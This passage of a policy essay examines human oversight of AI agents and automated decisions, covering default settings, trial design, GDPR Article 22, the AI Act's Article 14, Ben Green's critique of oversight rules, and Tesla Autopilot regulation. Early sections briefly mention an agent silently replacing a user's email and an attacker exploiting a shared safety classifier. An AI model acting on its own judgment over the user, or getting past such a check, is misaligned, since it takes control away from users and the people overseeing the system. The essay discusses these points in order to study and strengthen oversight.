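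The revised Spec also addresses reflective endorsement. If a user may come to regret a request, such as sending an angry email, the model can say so and help her think it through. But it shouldn't "treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision she has already made. An agent may therefore ask whether she is sure before sending the email, but it may not replace her email with a kinder one without telling her.

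### The case against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers want a limit on AI autonomy that no developer could lift. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank AI systems by how far the model controls what the program does. At the bottom, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up control, and that safety risks are the most worrying because they can lead to deaths.

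Mitchell and colleagues recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems. If a machine had been in charge of the response, that check might not have happened. They therefore favour agents that leave people some control, and want developers to build reliable ways for people to exercise it.

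Coding agents already write and run new code, so they meet part of the description of the top level of autonomy. But a classifier can block their actions, and users can stop them. Whether Mitchell and colleagues' objection applies to auto mode therefore depends on how reliably these restrictions work.

The tester study is evidence against equating human control with permission prompts. People who were formally in control approved most of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check stopped far more than they did. More AI autonomy with a good safeguard can be safer than less autonomy with a weak one. The officers in 1980 could check the alarm against independent information, which a tired programmer reviewing a command often doesn't have.

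Even so, the argument is right about a risk that average catch rates don't measure. Tired users make mistakes at different times and on different commands, but a flaw in a classifier that serves everyone could affect every user on the same day, and an attacker who finds it can exploit it repeatedly. The classifier is also an AI model, so it may fail to recognize the same problems as the agent it is checking. A developer who removes routine prompts should therefore keep other controls, such as spending limits, independent monitoring and a way to stop all its agents at once.

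### Why a default can seem to prove itself right

After a company changes a default, most users will probably have the new setting, whatever they would have chosen themselves. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein demonstrated this effect in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). In an online experiment, they asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and having to decide whether to be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% remained donors. When they had to choose with no default, 79% agreed.

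The choice was hypothetical and took almost no effort to change, yet the default nearly doubled the share of donors. If a government had looked only at the opt-in group, it would have concluded that most people didn't want to donate. The answers from the group without a default suggest that most of them were willing.

A company could make the same mistake with agents. If it starts everyone in an automatic mode and finds a year later that 90% are still there, it might report that users prefer automatic mode and use that figure to justify asking for their approval even less often. The same reasoning would have supported manual approval if the company had started everyone there, because the default produced the result.

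People's habits would reinforce the mistake, because after a year of rarely seeing a command, users would be less practised at judging one. If the company then tested manual approval, users might do badly, which would make approval prompts look even less useful.

Choosing against a default is better evidence of a preference than leaving it in place. Programmers who turned off Claude Code's approval prompts before August 2026 made such a choice, as do users who now go back to manual approval. Neither group's choices show what the many users who never changed the setting prefer.

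### Checking whether the default is right

A developer can avoid this circularity by assigning defaults at random, which separates people who have a preference from people who accept whatever they get. The developer should also compare the two groups on how much they lose, how much time they spend on prompts, and how often other people complain about their agents. The trial should include only reasonably safe defaults, and the fixed limits should apply to everyone.

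Detecting rare harms requires large trials. If serious harm occurs in one session in 1,000 under one default and one in 2,000 under the other, the developer needs about 47,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It needs more if a few heavy users account for many of the sessions. A large company can collect this many sessions in days, but a small one may have to pool data with others or rely on planted test actions.

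The developer can also check the default by having some people choose a setting with none preselected. It could let them use each setting for a week, show them the error rates and the time they spent on prompts, and then ask them to pick. It should vary the order of the options and describe them plainly. If 70% choose an automatic check with a few prompts, that is a good reason to make it the default. If opinion is evenly split and people don't find the question a burden, the developer can keep asking new users to choose.

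The developer should also ask people again once the consequences are known, which takes longer for some actions than others. A client may reply to a badly worded email within a day, but a wrong payment may not appear until next month's statement, and a deleted receipt may not matter until a tax inspection. Before asking users whether they would keep the setting, the developer should tell them about the actions that went well and any mistakes they haven't noticed. It should include people who have stopped using the product, since they may have left because of the default. The photographer's clients should also be able to give their own views on errors that affected them.

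Developers still need to test whether the agent follows its rules. OpenAI publishes test scenarios that cover as much of its Model Spec as possible, and uses them to find where its models depart from the spec. But an agent could pass every scenario about asking before a payment even if the payment limit were ten times too high. The developer would discover the mistake only from what happened to users and what they thought of it.

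The checks may give conflicting results. Users might choose automatic deletion in a forced choice, then change their minds when they learn what the agent deleted. Their later answer should normally count for more because it is better informed. If they still favour whichever setting they started with, the developer has no clear preference to follow and should choose the setting whose mistakes are easier to repair. For deletions, that could mean keeping deleted items recoverable for longer instead of adding another prompt.

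The developer should decide before launch what results would make it change the default. It could commit to restoring deletion prompts if the automatic group's losses from wrong deletions outweighed the time saved, or if fewer than half of informed users would keep the setting. An outside reviewer should hold a dated copy of that commitment and have access to the results, because by the time they arrive the company may have customers, sales targets and a year of favourable usage figures that all depend on the default staying as it is.

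## Writing human control into law

A company that sets a default has to satisfy its customers, but a legislature represents citizens, including those who have never used an AI agent. For example, a job applicant rejected by an employer's agent can vote but can't change the agent's settings. A regulator therefore can't just copy the preferences that a developer measures among users, even if the measurements are accurate. It has to decide which preferences belong in a law and whether a law can deliver what people want.

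### Customers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in the 1980s that people have two kinds of preference. As consumers they pursue what they want for themselves, and as citizens they judge what would be right for the community. He had asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many would gladly have skied there and few expected to visit the wilderness, yet they overwhelmingly thought the government should not allow the resort. Sagoff admitted that he himself loved his car and hated the bus, yet voted for candidates who promised to tax petrol to pay for public transport.

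Sagoff thought that economists made a category mistake when they priced such convictions as if they were wants. A citizen's view is a judgement that reasons can support or undermine, while a price shows only how much somebody would give up. On this view, a programmer who approves every command without reading it can, without contradicting herself, vote for a law that requires a person to check every eviction notice. She can support the law without expecting to gain from it, whereas the analysts in a collective trap want a shared rule because it would benefit each of them.

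Critics reply that people give up nothing when they state a preference in a vote or poll. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky developed this argument in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). Suppose a law would cost a voter $500 a year in slower services, and her vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the outcome. Voting for the law then has an expected cost to her of a twentieth of a cent, so she can express her concern for human dignity at almost no expense. She might choose differently if the decision were hers alone, because supporting the law would then cost her the full $500.

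The two explanations are hard to tell apart. In 2008 about 63% of California's voters backed a measure to give farm animals, including laying hens, more room, although most eggs on sale then came from caged hens. Sagoff could say that people had shopped as consumers and voted as citizens, while Brennan and Lomasky could say that people gave up little by voting for the measure.

The critics' reply is a good reason to distrust a poll that doesn't mention a rule's drawbacks, but it doesn't make purchases or clicks a better guide to public questions, because people who buy or click may ignore the harm to others. A regulator can address both problems by telling citizens what a rule's drawbacks are and whom it would protect. It might ask whether a person should decide every claim for housing benefit if that lengthened the average wait from two days to three weeks. Sagoff's view allows this question,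 because citizens can treat the longer wait as one reason among others without using it to measure what their convictions are worth.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22, in *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank's automatic refusal of a mortgage could be such a decision.

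Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. In the contract and consent cases, she can still give her side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

The law thus assumes that a person who takes part in a decision will influence it, and that people who get an automated decision will know about their right to human involvement and use it.

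An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm". The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score, even though a lender formally makes the final decision.

Article 22 is still in force in the EU, but it may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises it in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) because it would no longer frame the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a first compromise draft among member states had dropped that proposal. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed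 their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own.

Britain has already replaced the article, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. Under the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The main restriction now covers decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations may automate most other significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could require more than a click.

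### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that edits a programmer's code or orders her groceries would not normally be in this category. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

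- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

No company has to comply with these rules yet. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside regulated products. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until late 2027 only contracts can settle whether a company's human fallback is real.

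According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Article 22 seems to require a person to take part in each decision, whereas an overseer under Article 14 can watch a system and step in when necessary. The paper argues that a good overseer may protect people better than someone who must take part every time. One recruiter who can stop and investigate a faulty screening tool may do more for applicants than ten who each approve 500 rejections a day.

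The law addresses overreliance mainly by requiring awareness of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain that providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must enable that awareness. The organisation that uses the system must assign trained and competent staff with enough authority. For example, a provider could display an excellent warning about automation bias on every screen, while the bank using the system gives its staff forty seconds for each loan application.

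Awareness may also not be enough. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Trained professionals were evidently still prone to the bias, although the figure doesn't show that the AI made them worse overall, because it describes only the errors that remained.

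Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. If each checker would accept 20% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 4%. If the second checker always trusted the first, the rate would stay at 20%, so adding a second person helps only if that person checks the match separately.

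### Ben Green's review

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, the legal scholar Ben Green (2021) examined whether people can do what such rules require. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He found that none of the seven defined the word precisely.

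He concluded that people often can't provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure. In the studies he reviewed, people had trouble telling accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, so they followed bad advice and rejected good advice. Explanations sometimes increased their trust in wrong recommendations. Training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they were.

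Judges in several American jurisdictions, by contrast, often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which led to more detention. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Some regulators have suggested treating a decision as fully automated if the human almost never disagrees. Green objects that frequent overrides may make decisions worse. Suppose software decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 80 of the mistakes but also reverses 5% of the 9,900 correct decisions, which adds 495 new mistakes and raises the total from 100 to 515. Her review would reduce mistakes only if she reversed fewer than about 0.8% of the correct decisions. A regulator who knew only that she had overruled the software 575 times might have taken this as evidence of good, independent review.

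Green's second objection is that human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable and shift the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology's suppliers blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the suppliers were responsible for its use.

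Green doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide alone. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits, and decisions that depend heavily on individual circumstances would remain mainly human. An agency that planned to rely on human oversight would have to show through testing that it works, first with ordinary volunteers, then with the professionals who would use the system, and again after launch. The agency would publish the evidence, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

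This reverses the burden of proof, because the law would presume that oversight doesn't work until the agency shows otherwise. It is demanding for a small agency, and an elected council may misread a technical report. But it gives the public a say before anyone is harmed and lets citizens reject a system even if it works as intended.

The strongest objection to Green's pessimism is that some people do oversee algorithms well. In his review, he acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County followed faulty risk scores less often than correct ones. He also accepts that better design could help, such as making people record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. His proposal allows for both points, because an agency with good overseers should be able to pass the test.

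### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Research since Green's review mostly supports his doubts. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were equally likely to follow a fair system and a discriminatory one. According to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias but didn't remove the influence of people's existing prejudices. In interviews, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

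The design of the AI system therefore affected outcomes more than the presence of an overseer did. But nobody could tell from a single application that a system was biased. An overseer who saw the results of a thousand applications, broken down by sex, would have had a much better chance of detecting the bias. A law could require employers to give overseers that information.

An experiment at the University of Washington had a similar result for race. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without help and then with recommendations that varied in bias. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their choices followed the bias. The researchers simulated the recommendations and the candidates, so real recruiters, who have more information and more to lose, might behave differently.

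Evidence from real courts is more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that in one trial judges followed a risk assessment's recommendations 70% of the time. It also describes a 2025 study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, perhaps because they were better at spotting relevant information that the algorithm lacked. An average for all judges would not reveal this group. A government could try to let only the best judges override the algorithm, but choosing whose judgement counted would threaten judicial independence.

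Practice alone may not make people good overseers. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. They want the AI Act to require tests of human oversight. They also acknowledge successes, such as drivers who have intervened when an autonomous car was in danger, but those drivers could see the danger for themselves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues more generally that oversight works only if errors are detectable, the overseer can spot them, and the available interventions are effective.

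### Accountability and dignity

Some defenders of human oversight argue that, regardless of accuracy, someone who loses her home or her benefits is entitled to an explanation from a person who has considered her situation and can answer for the decision. A machine can produce reasons, but nobody can discipline it, vote it out or put it on trial. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) describes objecting to an automated decision as a process that restores a person's "status and dignity".

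This argument can justify some loss of accuracy, but a legislature should be open about whom that loss would harm. Suppose software would wrongly refuse 100 disabled people a parking permit each year, and human officials would wrongly refuse 120. If the law required officials to decide, 20 more people would go without a permit so that everyone could have a human decision. Some applicants would accept that trade and others would not. A quick automated decision, with a human hearing for anyone who was refused and wanted one, would serve both groups better.

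The argument also requires more than a human signature. An official who approves a refusal in two seconds hasn't listened to anyone, and if she lacks the power to change the result, she can't fairly be held accountable for it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* holds that overseers need the authority to decide freely and time to use it. Green's Detroit case shows the danger of assigning accountability to the nearest employee. A law meant to ensure accountability should name the senior official or company that chose the system.

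### Tesla's Autopilot and drivers who stop watching

Partial driving automation shows what regulators can do when people don't supervise a machine as they should. In 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. It identified 211 frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. Foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to have played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

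NHTSA concluded from these crashes that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak for a system that could be used so freely. It did not treat the crashes as the drivers' fault, even though Tesla had told them to pay attention. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States, nearly all that it had sold there, though it disagreed with the regulator's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering on roads it didn't suit, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive.

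In April 2024 NHTSA closed that investigation and opened another into whether the remedy worked, because updated cars had kept crashing. NHTSA noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. A safeguard that users can decline may miss the people who most need it, since inattentive drivers have the most reason to turn it off. NHTSA could justify overriding that choice because a crash also endangers other people.

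Since July 2026, the EU has required all new cars sold there to include a system that warns distracted drivers. At speeds above 50 kilometres an hour, it must warn a driver who has looked away from the road for about three and a half seconds. A United Nations regulation in force since September 2024 requires partly automated cars to give an inattentive driver escalating warnings and to come to a stop if the driver doesn't respond. It also forbids manufacturers from describing the cars' automation in a misleading way.

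Watching a driver's eyes works better than sensing the steering wheel, because drivers learn to satisfy the wheel sensor with a nudge. But a driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else. A rule that made employees spend ten seconds on each of an agent's permission prompts would have the same weakness, because they could wait without reading. Monitoring is also intrusive. EU law limits what driver-monitoring systems may record and keep, and office workers would have reason to want similar protection.

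### Four rules compared

A legislature that wants people to keep control over AI has at least four kinds of rule to choose from.

| Rule | What it encodes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory approval: a person must approve each decision | The stated wish that a human should decide | People approve without looking |
| A right to demand a human | The affected person's own choice in her own case | People don't know about the right, or find it too hard to use |
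| A performance standard: overseers must catch errors in tests | The protection that people want from oversight | The test is easier than the real work |
| Liability: whoever deploys or supplies the system pays for harm | The victim's claim to compensation, with the choice of safeguards left to the company | Victims don't discover the harm, can't prove it or can't afford to sue |

Mandatory approval is the easiest rule to write and check, but a record of approvals can be nearly worthless as evidence that anyone considered the decisions. Laws and regulations in many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. ProPublica found that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, using a system that didn't require them to open the patient's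 file. Mandatory approval works better for rare decisions, because the person then has time to think and can consult something other than the machine's recommendation.

A right to demand human review directs reviewers to the cases where someone wants their attention, and it respects people who prefer a fast automated answer. However, few people may use such a right even when they are dissatisfied. American health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed only about 0.2% of them, according to PBS News Hour. That low rate may not show satisfaction, because many patients received only vague explanations, and people may also not appeal because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences. A regulator could test this by telling a random group of patients clearly how to appeal, offering them help, and comparing their rates of appeal and success with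 those of other patients. If appeals rose from 0.2% to 5% and half succeeded, the regulator could no longer treat the original low rate as evidence that patients had accepted the denials.

A performance standard comes closest to Green's proposal. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes tests in which overseers monitor an AI system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. It contrasts these tests with checklists, which are simpler but don't show whether oversight works. Performance tests require expertise, and small samples give imprecise results. If an overseer caught 40 of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 91%.

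A company might also test its best staff when work is light and then double their workload. A regulator should therefore plant errors during normal work, without warning, and count both the errors that overseers catch and the correct decisions they reverse. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends reviewing individual cases too, since a high correction rate can mean good oversight or bad judgement. If an automatic check outperforms people, as Anthropic's classifier did with planted commands, the standard should let the company rely on it to catch errors and reserve human attention for hearings and stopping the system.

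Liability gives a company that must pay for mistakes a reason to find the cheapest effective safeguard, whether that is a spending limit, a better model or a person monitoring the system, without requiring human monitoring. The incentive weakens when few victims claim. Suppose a system makes 10,000 mistakes a year that cost people $500 each, and a $1 million safeguard would prevent half of them. If every victim claimed, the safeguard would save the company $2.5 million. If one in ten claimed, it would save only $250,000, and the company would do better to pay the claims.

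Large awards can make up for claims that are never brought. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a 22-year-old woman. The driver had been using Autopilot and had bent down to look for his phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million to punish it, and Tesla said it would appeal. The award is large enough to change a company's behaviour, but it came six years after the crash. Liability law may also not cover the loss. The EU's new product liability rules apply to products, including software, placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but they cover harms such as injury, property damage and lost data, so a job applicant rejected by a biased system would need a different law.

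The rules can support each other. For example, the law could require a city that uses an agent to assess housing benefit claims to prove before launch that its staff and software together catch most wrongful refusals. Anyone refused could request a hearing with one click, before an official with the power and time to reverse the decision, and the city could owe compensation if it cut off someone's benefit by mistake. Officials would not need to sign routine approvals.

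Somebody would still have to decide how many wrongful refusals the city may miss. As *Constitutive vs. Corrective* points out, there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Engineers can estimate that one more reviewer would prevent 30 wrongful refusals a year and delay every claim by a day, but citizens, including those who may one day claim the benefit, should decide whether the delay is worth it.
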